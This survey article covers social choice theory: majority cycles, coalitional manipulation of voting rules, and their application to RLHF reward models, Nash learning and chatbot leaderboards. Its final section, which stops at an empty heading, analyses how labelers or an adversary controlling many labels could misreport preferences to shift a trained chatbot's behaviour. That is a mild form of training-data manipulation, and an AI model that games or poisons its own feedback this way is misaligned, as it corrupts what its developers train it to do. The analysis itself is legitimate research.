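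Large electorates almost never have strictly single-peaked preferences. Boehmer and Schaar cite an analysis of two sets of more than 10,000 ballots from the 2002 Irish general election, in which over 95% of voters would have to be removed to make the rest single-peaked. Even among their own 6,000 small elections, only 1.3% were single-peaked, although 86% had a Condorcet winner. Majority rule can therefore avoid a cycle even when some voters don't fit the single-peaked pattern, as long as those voters are too few, or too divided among themselves, to create one.

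Models that place voters and candidates in a space of opinions, where each voter prefers closer candidates, capture much of this structure. Song reports that Nicolaus Tideman and Florenz Plassmann fitted such a model to real ballots and American survey data and found it matched them better than impartial culture did. They then simulated a million elections for each of several electorate sizes. With 1,000 voters, 0.53% of the elections had a cycle, and the rate approached zero as the number of voters grew.

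## Group manipulation in real ballots

Voters can have a reason to misreport their preferences even when an election has a Condorcet winner. Durand examined thousands of profiles built from American ranked ballots and from Netflix film ratings, and more than 99% of each set had a Condorcet winner. Durand's employer, Nokia, reports in its summary of the research, *Designing fair elections for intelligent agents*, that some group of voters could have improved the result for all its members by misreporting their preferences in more than 80% of the Netflix profiles under plurality.

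Studies of real ballots count opportunities for groups to manipulate the result because a single voter almost never decides a large election. This is true even under impartial culture, which keeps the leading alternatives close. But voters who prefer the same rival to the winner may make up a large share of the electorate. A profile is open to coalitional manipulation if a group of any size could misreport its preferences and elect an alternative that all its members prefer to the winner under honest voting, while everyone else votes honestly.

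In an example from Nokia, 45 of 100 voters rank A first, B second and C third, 40 rank B, C, A, and 15 rank C, B, A. Under plurality, A wins with 45 votes. If the 15 voters who favor C vote for B instead, B wins with 55, a result they prefer to A. Instant-runoff voting (IRV), the single-winner form of STV, eliminates C and transfers its 15 votes to B. B then wins when everyone votes sincerely, and no group can get a result it prefers by misreporting its preferences.

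IRV is vulnerable if the last 15 voters rank C, A, B instead. C's votes then go to A, who wins. But the 40 supporters of B prefer C to A, and if they put C first, C beats A by 55 to 45.

This second profile contains a majority cycle, and a group of voters can always manipulate these two rules when such a cycle occurs. If there is no Condorcet winner and no pair is tied, a majority prefers some other alternative to the winner and can elect it by ranking it first. But cycles account for very little of the manipulation possible in the real profiles, since fewer than 1% of them lack a Condorcet winner.

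### Why impartial culture can't rank the rules

Plurality shows why, under impartial culture, the probability of group manipulation tends to 1 for many rules. With k ≥ 3 alternatives, the winner gets only slightly more than 1/k of the votes, while about half the voters prefer any given rival to the winner. Those voters can easily elect the rival by all voting for it.

de Panafieu, Durand and Perarnau (2026), in *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV*, prove that plurality with runoff also has a limit of 1 when there are at least four alternatives. Under this rule, the two alternatives with the most first places go on to a second round. For IRV the limit stays below 1, at 34.7% with four alternatives and 96.2% with fourteen. But a model that gives 100% to plurality, Borda and maximin alike can't tell which of them is safest in practice.

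### How large a lead protects the winner

Durand instead used the perturbed culture, in which each voter adopts a fixed reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise ranks at random. Let A be the alternative at the top of the reference ranking. In a large electorate, A's share of first places is close to θ + (1 − θ)/k, and a share of about (1 − θ)/2 prefers a given rival B to A. Under plurality, B's supporters can succeed if they outnumber A's first places, which happens when

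θ < (k − 2)/(3k − 2).

With four alternatives, this threshold is 1/5. At θ = 10%, A has 32.5% of the first places, and the 45% of voters who prefer B to A could elect B. At θ = 30%, A has 47.5% of the first places, and the 35% who prefer B to A are too few to elect B.

Plurality with runoff is harder to manipulate. A would win a runoff against B, so B's supporters have to keep A out of it by lifting both B and a third alternative, C, above A in the first round. At θ = 10%, both need more than 32.5%. Voters who prefer A to B give B nothing and C about 11.25%, so the group would have to supply the other 53.75%, but it contains only 45% of the electorate. In general, manipulation is possible below

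θ = (k − 3)/(5k − 3),

which is 1/17, or 5.9%, for four alternatives. For three alternatives the threshold is zero.

As the electorate grows, the probability that a group can manipulate tends to 1 when θ is below a rule's threshold and to 0 when θ is above it. Durand proved that it approaches these limits exponentially fast. However, rules can be constructed that have no single threshold. Suppose a rule uses plurality when the number of voters is even and plurality with runoff when it is odd. With four alternatives and any θ between 1/17 and 1/5, the probability of manipulation in a large electorate would switch between nearly 1 and nearly 0 with each added voter.

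### The Super Condorcet Winner

For IRV the threshold is zero for any number of alternatives. Durand's proof uses a stronger version of the Condorcet winner, called a Super Condorcet Winner, which has more than an average share of first places in every set of alternatives that contains it and at least one other. With four alternatives, it must have more than 1/4 of the first places among all four, more than 1/3 in each set of three that includes it, and more than 1/2 against each rival.

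Suppose A is a Super Condorcet Winner and a group tries to elect B. For B to win, A must be eliminated in some round while B is still in the race. Everyone in the group prefers B to A, so none of their honest ballots would count for A in that round, and changing them can't take any votes away from A. A therefore still has more than the average number of votes. IRV eliminates the alternative with the fewest votes, which can't be more than the average, so A survives every such round.

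In the perturbed culture, A's expected share among any j remaining alternatives is θ + (1 − θ)/j, which exceeds 1/j when θ > 0. So in a large enough electorate, A is almost certain to be a Super Condorcet Winner, however weak the shared leaning.

IRV can resist manipulation without a Super Condorcet Winner, but under impartial culture this almost never happens in large electorates, as de Panafieu and colleagues proved. The limits of 34.7% and 96.2% are therefore the probabilities that no such winner exists. For three alternatives, the same Gaussian calculation as for majority cycles gives

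1/4 − (3/4π) arcsin(1/3) = 16.9%,

exactly halfway between Guilbaud's 8.77% and the 25% that three independent margins would produce.

### Thresholds for other rules

Durand's 2026 paper *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* extends the analysis to the other standard ranking-based rules. A lower threshold means a smaller shared leaning among voters is enough to protect the result from manipulation.

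| Rule | How it picks the winner | Threshold | k = 4 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRV | Repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the fewest first places | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Plurality with runoff | Top two alternatives meet in a second round | (k − 3)/(5k − 3) | 5.9% | 14.9% |
| Maximin | Best result in its worst head-to-head contest | 1/7 | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Baldwin | Repeatedly eliminates the lowest Borda score | (k − 2)/(4k − 5) | 18.2% | 22.9% |
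| Plurality | Most first places | (k − 2)/(3k − 2) | 20.0% | 28.6% |
| Black | Condorcet winner if there is one, otherwise Borda winner | 1/4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Coombs | Repeatedly eliminates the alternative with the most last places | (k − 1)/(3k − 1) | 27.3% | 31.0% |
| Bucklin | Best median position | (k − 2)/(2k − 2) | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Borda | Most points | (k − 2)/(k + 1) | 40.0% | 72.7% |
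| Kim–Roush | Repeatedly eliminates all alternatives with more last places than average | (k − 2)/k | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Veto | Fewest last places | 1 | 100% | 100% |

Ranked pairs, Schulze and Young have the same threshold as maximin, while Nanson, Kemeny and Dodgson have the same threshold as Baldwin. Slater has the same threshold as Black, as does Copeland when there are five or more alternatives.

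The threshold of 1/7 for maximin comes from a tactic called burying. B's supporters already prefer B to A, so they can't increase B's vote against A, but they can lower A's vote against a third alternative C by ranking C above A. Then only voters who prefer A to both B and C still support A against C. Their share is θ + (1 − θ)/3, and the tactic can work if this is less than B's share against A, (1 − θ)/2. The two shares are equal at θ = 1/7, whatever the number of alternatives.

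When θ is above 1/4, more than half the electorate prefers A to both B and C, so burying can't even make A lose to C. A rule that always elects a Condorcet winner when one exists therefore can't have a threshold above 1/4, and Black's rule is as vulnerable as any such rule can be.

### American ballots and film ratings

The American data come from FairVote and cover 162 political elections with 3 to 11 candidates and 1,560 to 299,107 voters. The Netflix data consist of 2,243 sets of 3 to 11 films, each rated by 1,000 to 91,880 users. Many voters left their ballots incomplete, and many users gave the same rating to more than one film. Durand filled in the missing preferences at random, 62 times per election and five times per set of films. He then used software to search each resulting profile for a group that could manipulate it.

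Groups could manipulate IRV in at most 4.1% of the Netflix profiles and 3.7% of the FairVote profiles. For the Netflix data, Nokia puts the rate at over 40% for plurality with runoff, over 80% for plurality and close to 100% for the worst rules. The 40% average includes sets of three films, for which plurality with runoff is identical to IRV. Even with more films, IRV's rate stays below 12%.

Super Condorcet Winners exist in 94.1% of the Netflix profiles and 96.2% of the FairVote profiles, and they account for at least 98% of the cases in which IRV is safe. The condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because an alternative with a modest general advantage tends to be above average in every set at once.

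Most rules are much less vulnerable to group manipulation in the FairVote data than in the Netflix data. One candidate has more than half of the first places in 37% of the FairVote profiles, compared with 5% of the Netflix profiles. No group can overturn that candidate's win under plurality, so groups can manipulate plurality in at most 63% of the FairVote profiles. In 41% of the FairVote profiles and 7% of the Netflix profiles, the Condorcet winner has broad enough support that no group can manipulate any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner.

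### Where the predictions hold and where they fail

The rates differ greatly between the two datasets, but the order of the rules is much the same. For five alternatives, this order closely matches the order of the thresholds, with Bucklin and Coombs as the main exceptions. Durand didn't fit the model to either dataset, and the prediction uses only the number of alternatives. The thresholds predict the order because elections differ in how far ahead the strongest alternative is, and a rule that needs a larger lead is vulnerable in more of them. They don't predict the rates, which depend on how often leads of each size occur.

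Rules with the same threshold also behave alike. With at least five alternatives, rates differ by less than 0.5 percentage points within the maximin group and within the Baldwin group in both datasets, apart from some Dodgson profiles that the software couldn't settle. In the Netflix data, plurality with runoff loses its advantage over maximin at seven or eight alternatives, whereas the model predicts nine.

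The predictions are weaker for rules that depend on the lower part of the ballot. Coombs is more open to manipulation than its threshold suggests, while Bucklin does worse than predicted with three films and better with more. Veto and Kim–Roush have nearly identical manipulation rates in practice, despite different thresholds. Much of this is probably because the perturbed culture distributes last places unrealistically. The last alternative in the reference ranking is unpopular, but A gets as many last places as the alternatives in between, whereas a popular alternative would normally get fewer. Durand suggests that the Mallows model, in which rankings closer to the reference ranking are more likely, may suit these rules better. In a preliminary analysis, IRV's threshold was also zero in that model.

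Single-peaked preferences may be a more serious problem for IRV. *New Simulation Results on Coalitional Manipulation* (2014) compared 22 voting systems and found IRV and its variants generally the most resistant, but this did not seem to hold when preferences were single-peaked. Suppose 40 voters rank left, centre, right; 35 rank right, centre, left; and 25 rank centre, left, right. The centre candidate beats both others head to head but has only a quarter of the first-place votes, so there is no Super Condorcet Winner. IRV eliminates the centre candidate and elects the left one. If the 35 supporters of the right put the centre candidate first, that candidate wins with 60 votes, and those 35 voters prefer this to a win for the left.

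If the voting system first checked for a Condorcet winner, the centre candidate would win here without anyone lying. Durand (2015), in *Towards less manipulable voting systems*, proved that adding this check makes almost all classical voting systems strictly less open to manipulation.

### What one voter can expect to gain

In a 2024 study summarised in the JOP Blog's *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there*, Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki compared plurality and IRV from the point of view of an individual who doesn't know how others will vote. They used 160 election surveys with about 220,000 respondents to calculate how much each person could expect to gain by casting the best possible ballot instead of an honest one.

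If voters can predict the result fairly precisely and few others vote strategically, the average expected gain from voting strategically is about five times as high under plurality as under IRV. The gap widens when predictions are less precise and strategic voting is more common. But when predictions are precise and everyone else votes honestly, a larger share of voters can benefit under IRV, though by smaller amounts. Under IRV, a voter whose favourite would lose the final round to the candidate they like least may do better by helping a stronger compromise candidate reach that round.

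Simulations in *The probability of casting a pivotal vote* produced similar chances of a decisive vote under the two systems, which suggests that opportunities for strategic voting may be similar too. This doesn't directly contradict Eggers and Nowacki, because they measured only what a voter gains by voting strategically instead of honestly, and an honest ballot can also be decisive.

### Information, coordination and regret

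The main objection to counting coalitional manipulation is that real groups may be unable to carry it out. In the plurality example with four alternatives and θ = 10%, B trails A by 10% of the electorate, so with 100,000 voters, more than 10,000 would have to switch from C or D to B while A's supporters did nothing in response.

Other rules require more planning. Suppose voters rank four alternatives at random, and everyone who prefers B to the honest winner joins a scheme to elect B under plurality with runoff. Between two thirds and three quarters of them must vote for B, and the rest for a third alternative. For IRV, de Panafieu and colleagues construct schemes that need only a tiny fraction of a large electorate. But some members must first get the right alternatives eliminated, while others spread their votes so that every remaining rival overtakes the honest winner. A count of manipulable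 profiles doesn't measure these differences in difficulty. Nokia argues that strategic voting is a more pressing problem when the voters are software agents, which may have the computing power to work out complex strategies.

De Panafieu and his co-authors accept that large-scale coordination may be unrealistic. They interpret the rate as a measure of regret after an honest vote, which requires no advance planning. In Nokia's first example, the 15 supporters of C would see from the result that they could have stopped A by voting for B. On this reading, the Netflix figures mean that honest voting under plurality would leave some group regretting its votes in more than 80% of cases.

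This interpretation assumes that people vote honestly. In a laboratory experiment on IRV, Dellis and Kröger (2024) confirmed that its complexity hinders strategic voting, but found that voters tend to fall back on rules of thumb instead of ranking candidates honestly. The FairVote ballots come from IRV elections, so they may differ from voters' true preferences, in which case the manipulation rates calculated from them would also be inaccurate.

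## Cycles in human feedback on AI outputs

Companies that train chatbots also aggregate preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores every response, and then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. The labelers are the voters, the possible responses to a prompt are the alternatives, and the scores give the group's ranking. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that when labelers inherently disagree, fitting a reward model is a form of preference aggregation, not just statistical estimation.

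### Fitting rewards to pairwise choices

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, under which a labeler prefers a response with reward r to one with reward s with probability 1/(1 + e^(s − r)). This probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when r exceeds s by 1. Training fits the rewards to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose labelers compare every pair of responses equally often, and each response can have any reward. The best-fitting rewards make each response's average predicted win rate equal its average actual win rate, because otherwise a small change to its reward would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so the rewards rank the responses by their actual win rates. The Borda count gives the same order, since a response gets a point each time a labeler ranks a rival below it. Halpern and colleagues trace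 the equation between predicted and actual win rates to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournaments.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red, green, blue, and three rank blue, red, green. Blue is the Condorcet winner, beating each rival by three votes to two. But red wins 7 of its 10 individual comparisons, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward model ranks red first. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.31 for red, 0 for blue and −1.24 for green. These rewards imply that 58% of people prefer red to blue, but 60% prefer blue. Without green, the model would rank blue first, so it violates IIA, as the Borda count does.

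A reward model can therefore contradict a majority even when there is no cycle. Some developers reduce the labels for each pair to the majority's choice before fitting the rewards. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. In the example, it ranks blue first, then red, then green. When there are no ties or cycles, it always reproduces the majority ranking.

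In practice, a reward model can't set each reward independently, because it computes all of them from features of the responses with one set of parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that such a model can contradict the majority ranking, and even a unanimous preference, when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree in those features. The number of majority verdicts a trained reward model gets wrong therefore doesn't measure how many cycles the labelers' preferences contain.

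### Some cycle is almost certain among many responses

A reward model matches a majority verdict if it gives the preferred response the higher reward. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair ties, some set of rewards matches every verdict exactly when there is no majority cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, matching all three verdicts would require A's reward to be higher than itself. Without a cycle, the verdicts form a ranking, and any rewards that decrease down the ranking match every verdict. The result covers every way of choosing rewards, not just Bradley–Terry.

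They then show that cycles are hard to avoid when there are many responses. Under impartial culture with at least three labelers, the probability of at least one majority cycle among k responses is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂k),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. From this they conclude that reward-based methods cannot fully align a model with human preferences.

Their constants are unspecified, but splitting the responses into separate groups of three, as in the earlier bound on complete rankings, gives numerical bounds. With three labelers, each group avoids a cycle with probability 17/18, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or 43%, for 30 responses and at least 85% for 100. Using groups of eight raises these bounds to 69% and 98%, because eight responses have no Condorcet winner in 27.1% of cases.

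But "at least one cycle" is a weak statement about 100 responses, because they contain 161,700 triples. On average, about 9,000 of these triples (5.6%) are cyclic. A random triple from a longer list is no more likely to be cyclic.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows the same contrast with metrics as the voters. It compares language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, using six metrics such as accuracy and running time. It counts a subject as cyclic if any three of the metrics produce a majority cycle among any three models, and 51 subjects meet this definition. Because there are 20 possible sets of three metrics and many possible sets of three models, this count is weak evidence of how often a given set of three models forms a cycle.

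When majority verdicts form cycles, a reward model must get some of them wrong. Reversing the verdict on one pair among k responses can break at most k − 2 cyclic triples, since only that many triples contain the pair. If 5.56% of triples are cyclic, any ranking must therefore contradict the majority on at least a third of that percentage of pairs, or 1.85%. With three labelers who rank a long list at random, the Borda ranking contradicts the majority on many more, 19 pairs in 120, or 15.8%. These disagreements occur when one labeler places two responses far apart and the other two, who prefer the opposite order, place them close together.

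### More responses or more labelers

Liu and colleagues also prove a version for responses of unequal quality, using the Luce model. Each response has a positive weight, and a labeler ranks the responses by repeatedly choosing one from those remaining, with probability proportional to its weight. A labeler therefore ranks a response with weight a above one with weight b with probability a/(a + b), as in the Bradley–Terry formula. If all weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, the probability that a cycle exists still approaches 1 exponentially as responses are added, but the constants now depend on the number of labelers as well as the bounds.

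For three labelers and three responses with weights a, b and c, the probability of a cycle is

12(abc)² / [(a + b + c)³(a + b)(b + c)(c + a)].

Equal weights give a 5.56% chance of a cycle, and weights of 1, 2 and 4 give 2.5%. Unequal quality therefore makes cycles rarer in a small group but doesn't eliminate them. With 101 labelers, the same unequal weights give a probability below 0.1%, because two thirds of labelers are expected to prefer the best response to the second best, and the second best to the worst. For any fixed list of responses with unequal weights, a large enough group of labelers will almost certainly have majority preferences that follow the order of the weights, so cycles disappear, as they do in the perturbed culture.

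These two results are compatible because they take the limits in different orders. Suppose the weights run from 1 to 2, with the same ratio between each weight and the next. With ten responses, the expected margin between neighbours is 3.8% of the labelers, which exceeds the typical chance fluctuation once there are about 700 labelers. With 100 responses, the margin is only 0.35%, and exceeding the fluctuation takes about 80,000 labelers. Adding responses while the number of labelers stays fixed eventually makes neighbouring responses so similar that chance decides the contests between them, and three such responses can form a cycle. Adding labelers to a fixed list of responses eventually makes every expected margin larger than the typical fluctuation.

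*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites Liu and colleagues for the claim that a cycle becomes almost certain "as the annotator pool grows". This confuses the number of labelers with the number of responses. Adding labelers makes a cycle among a fixed set of unequal responses less likely in the long run. Even under impartial culture, adding labelers raises the cycle rate for three responses only from 5.56% to 8.77%.

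### What a cycle costs a reward model

Dong and colleagues examine how well a reward model can predict the share of labelers who prefer each response. Reward models typically compute the reward from a list of numbers that represents the response, called an embedding, so two responses with the same embedding must receive the same reward. Dong and colleagues divide the prediction error that a perfect predictor would avoid into two parts. The embedding loss comes from giving the same embedding to responses that people tell apart, and the agreement cost arises because no set of rewards can reproduce the remaining preferences.

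In their example, each of three responses beats the next with probability 2/3, in a cycle. Under Bradley–Terry, each response's reward would have to be log 2 higher than the next one's. These three differences would add up to 3 log 2, but reward differences around a closed loop always add up to zero. A reward model therefore minimizes its average loss by giving all three responses the same reward, which predicts 50% for each pair. Its loss is then 0.693, compared with 0.637 for predicting the true probabilities.

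A more detailed embedding reduces the embedding loss, but it may expose more preferences that no rewards can reproduce. Dong and colleagues tested this on joke ratings (Jester), sushi rankings (Sushi) and people's comparisons of chatbot answers (MT-Bench). As the embeddings became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate embedding size.

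The agreement cost is also positive when win rates form a ranking but don't fit the Bradley–Terry formula, so a rising cost doesn't show that cycles are common. If A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time, there is no cycle. But under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, so the first two results imply that A beats C only 69% of the time, and the agreement cost is positive. For the three real datasets, Dong and colleagues plot the two losses, which can't be converted into a share of cyclic triples.

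*Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) fits a model to the Jester joke ratings. In the strongest three-joke cycle the model predicts, each joke beats the next with a probability of at least 59%. If every person ranks the jokes consistently, this minimum can't exceed 2/3, because each person can agree with at most two of the three steps in the cycle. The 59% figure is the most extreme case in a model built to allow cycles, so it doesn't indicate how often cycles occur.

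### Few datasets can reveal a cycle

Detecting a majority cycle directly requires several people's judgments on all three pairs among the same three responses. Few AI feedback datasets have even several labels per pair. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), public preference data that keep each person's labels are scarce. In PRISM, only one participant judges each conversation, so no two people rate the same item. HelpSteer2 contains only combined scores, without the labelers' identities.

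MultiPref is better suited, with 10,461 comparisons between responses from six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. But four labels per comparison are still few, because if opinion is evenly divided, they split two against two 37.5% of the time, leaving no majority. *Whose Gold?* finds that the crowdworkers and the experts disagreed substantially about individual items but ranked the six models identically. The rankings matched partly because there were only six models to rank. A disturbance of the same size would change the order of a ten-model leaderboard with probability 86%.

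*TASTE* (2026), a study of graphic design, comes closest to counting cycles directly. Several designers judged the same AI-generated designs on nine criteria. If they had ranked the designs at random, a cycle would have appeared in 21.1% of the sets, or about 17 of the 80 tested on each criterion. The observed rate was at or below this level on all nine criteria and significantly below it on four, so the designers seem to agree somewhat more than random rankings would. However, the nine results are probably not independent, since they concern the same designs.

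*TASTE* interprets the low rates as evidence of a weak shared order plus individual noise, and as ruling out factions with different tastes. The second conclusion is too strong. If the designers split into two camps with opposite rankings, the majority ranking is that of the larger camp, so there is no cycle. Three camps can produce a cycle, as in an example in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), where the camps rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB and each contains less than half of the people. A low cycle rate is evidence against this kind of three-way split, but not against factions in general.

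### Cycles from too few votes

Chance creates cycles more easily in AI feedback than in elections. When every voter ranks all three alternatives, the consistency of each ranking keeps the probability of a majority cycle below 9% under impartial culture. That consistency doesn't limit cycles if different people judge A against B, B against C, and C against A. Three equally good responses then form a cycle 25% of the time, provided no pair ties.

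Differences in quality between outputs do little to prevent cycles when there are few votes. Suppose people prefer A to B with probability 55%, B to C with probability 55%, and A to C with probability 60%. With 21 independent votes on each pair, the majority verdicts form a cycle about 17% of the time. With 1,001 votes on each pair, they form one less than once in a million cases.

*Game Arena* (2026) shows this effect in a tournament of eight AI models playing the party game Werewolf. The full results contained no cycles. New samples drawn at random from these results contained an average of 0.047 cycles each, and the average rose to 2.05 when the researchers reduced each sample to 1,000 games. These cycles came from too few games. Researchers should check for the same cause when they find a cycle in a small set of human judgments, before attributing it to conflicting values.

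### Chatbot votes in four languages

LMArena is a website where people enter a prompt, compare the answers of two AI models and vote for the better one. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses 37,109 of these votes, covering 23 models and prompts in English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. The alternatives being ranked are models, and people vote on different prompts, so a cycle could arise because models are good at different tasks, even if everyone agreed on which answers were best.

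Khalaf and colleagues' method selected a single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the pooled votes. The method is a maximal lottery, which picks an alternative at random, with probabilities set so that no rival beats the pick more than half the time on average. It always selects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise usually spreads its probability over several alternatives. The LMArena result therefore means that no other model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro head to head, although there could still be cycles among the weaker models.

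Khalaf and colleagues also looked for pairs of models on which language groups disagreed. For the five most disputed pairs, they report a 42% to 47% probability that two groups, drawn at random in proportion to their votes, have opposite majorities. This probability would be the same if one vote had decided the result in every language. For Gemini 2.0 Flash against Opus 4, the data contain 54 comparisons in English, where the majority preferred one model, and 32 in the other three languages combined, where each majority preferred the other model. The reported 46.7% equals 2 × (54/86) × (32/86).

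Some of these majorities come from very few votes, such as the Chinese result for that pair, which is based on five comparisons. Even if two models were equally good in every language, the English majority would differ from the majorities in all three other languages about one time in eight, ignoring ties. Khalaf and colleagues picked the most disputed cases from 253 possible pairs, so chance could explain much of the disagreement in these examples.

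Some of the differences between languages nevertheless seem to be real. Khalaf and colleagues designed a "robust lottery" over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4 to give the worst-served language group the best result possible. On votes held back for testing, robust lotteries raised the win rates of the worst-served groups and modestly lowered those of the best-served ones. Groups can thus disagree enough to affect the choice of model even when their pooled votes have a clear winner.

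### When a single judge is inconsistent

Developers often use a language model instead of people to compare responses, and the model's verdicts may form a cycle. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) documents such cycles in an AI judge's comparisons of three models' answers to the same instruction. These cycles come from a single judge, so they aren't majority cycles. Liu and colleagues exclude single-judge cycles by assuming that each labeler has a consistent ranking.

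In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether random errors could explain cyclic preferences. They repeatedly asked seven language models to compare pairs of items, varying the wording and the order of the options. In one task, a runaway car had to hit one of two people. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the inconsistencies were too large to be random noise around a single ranking.

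Their test also detects inconsistencies other than cycles. If a judge's choices follow a single ranking with independent noise, and the judge prefers A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time, then the judge should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 70% would fail the test without creating a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model's answers combine several consistent rankings, much like the votes of a divided electorate. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted the answers better than one with a single ranking. But it isn't clear that these rankings represent different values. One task was to compare the populations of US cities, which has only one correct ranking. Yet describing OLMo 3 7B's answers took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings on this task, compared with 2.4 on the moral dilemmas. Some of the extra rankings may therefore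 reflect systematic mistakes.

### Choosing at random instead of breaking the cycle

A reward model has to put one response in a cycle above the others, or give them all the same reward. A maximal lottery can randomize among several of them. For example, suppose 45% of people rank A, B, C; 35% rank B, C, A; and 20% rank C, A, B. Then A beats B with 65% of the votes, B beats C with 80%, and C beats A with 55%.

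| Response | Average win rate | Highest reward only | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 0% | 60% |
| B | 57.5% | 100% | 10% |
| C | 37.5% | 0% | 30% |

B has the highest reward because it does well on average, so a chatbot that always gives the highest-reward response chooses B, although 65% of people prefer A to B. The maximal lottery usually chooses A. Against a rival that always answers A, B or C, it wins half the time on average. In this example, the probability of each response is 1 minus twice the share of people who rank it second. The largest group ranks B second, which raises its Borda score but lowers its probability in the lottery.

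Nash learning from human feedback, a method Google DeepMind introduced, applies this idea to training. Instead of a reward model, developers train a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. They then train the chatbot against versions of itself, aiming for a mix of responses that no other mix beats more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this method approximates a maximal lottery.

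Liu and colleagues show that, without ties, Nash learning settles on a single response exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise randomizes among at least three. Responses in a cycle below a Condorcet winner therefore get zero probability, and some responses in the top cycle may too. These results apply to Nash learning without the penalty that normally keeps a chatbot close to its original behaviour.

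Liu and colleagues argue that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences because Condorcet winners become rare as responses are added. But Nash learning mixes responses because of a cycle in majority preferences, and a minority can exist without such a cycle. If 51% of people rank the same response first, Nash learning gives it all the probability, however strongly the other 49% object. The maximal lottery for the pooled LMArena votes also put all its probability on one model.

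A separate argument for Nash learning considers how much people benefit from the responses. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for labelers whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with utilities between 0 and 1 and a parameter η that measures how closely the choices follow these utilities. For large η, the best possible average utility is at most about η/2 times what Nash learning achieves. No method can guarantee a smaller ratio if each labeler makes only one comparison. For a chatbot that always gives the highest-reward response, the worst-case ratio is at least about η, twice the bound for Nash learning.

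In practice, the penalty also prevents RLHF from always choosing the highest-reward response. RLHF multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is its reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. In a perfectly balanced cycle all rewards are equal, so in theory the original probabilities don't change. But Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that random variation in training would probably give one response a slightly higher reward. At β = 30, a lead of 0.1 over the other responses multiplies its probability relative to theirs by about 20.

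Khalaf and colleagues warn that maximal lotteries can also be sensitive to small changes. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by one percentage point, the lottery gives every response a probability of one third. If one person in a hundred then switches from preferring C to preferring A, A beats C by one point and gets all the probability. With a few dozen votes per pair, sampling noise alone can cause a shift this large, so a random mix of responses may reflect too little data rather than a divided public.

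## Strategic and fragile votes in AI feedback

People who know that their answers will shape a chatbot may have the same reasons as voters to misreport their preferences. A reward model that ranks responses by average win rate can be manipulated with the same tactics as the Borda count. In the earlier example with three colours, red gets the highest reward, with 7 wins to blue's 6, although three of the five people rank blue first, red second and green third. If two of these three claim to prefer green to red, red drops to 5 wins and blue gets the highest reward with 6. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that this implicit Borda count can give labelers a reason to misreport.

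The quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem apply to rules that choose a single winner from complete, uniformly random rankings. Training on feedback differs from this setting in several ways, so the theorems don't show how often such a lie would work.

### From one winner to a policy

Training produces a policy, which assigns a probability to every possible response to every prompt. A reward model generalizes from one comparison to other prompts, so a labeler could lie about which of two responses they prefer, when they hardly care about either, to influence responses they care about more.

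A single label can also shift the chatbot's behavior slightly. Suppose 60 of 100 labelers prefer response A to response B, the chatbot gave the two equally often before training, and β, the strength with which training favors high rewards, is 1. After training, the chatbot gives A 60% of the time. If one labeler switches from A to B, this falls to 59%, while the winner of a majority vote would stay the same. At β = 10, the same switch lowers A's probability from 98.3% to 97.4%. On nearly every profile, a labeler may therefore be able to gain by lying, but the gain may be very small, so its size is more informative than the share of manipulable profiles.

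Usually only a few people judge the same pair of responses, so each has a good chance of deciding the majority when opinion is divided. As in any majority vote between two options, nobody has a reason to lie about that pair alone. But if someone lies to influence other answers, the lie is more likely to change the majority when there are few judges.

Labelers and leaderboard users can also take part many times, but each voter has only one vote in the B/√n law for manipulation by B of n voters. Someone who supplies 500 of 50,000 labels controls more than √50,000 (about 224) of them. Xia also analysed an adversary who can alter a fixed share of the votes after seeing them all. However small that share is, the probability that the adversary can change the result stays above some positive constant as the electorate grows, at least under impartial culture and similar models, because a fixed share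 of n eventually exceeds √n. For a million votes, 0.1% is already 1,000, which equals √n.

### What one strategic labeler can do

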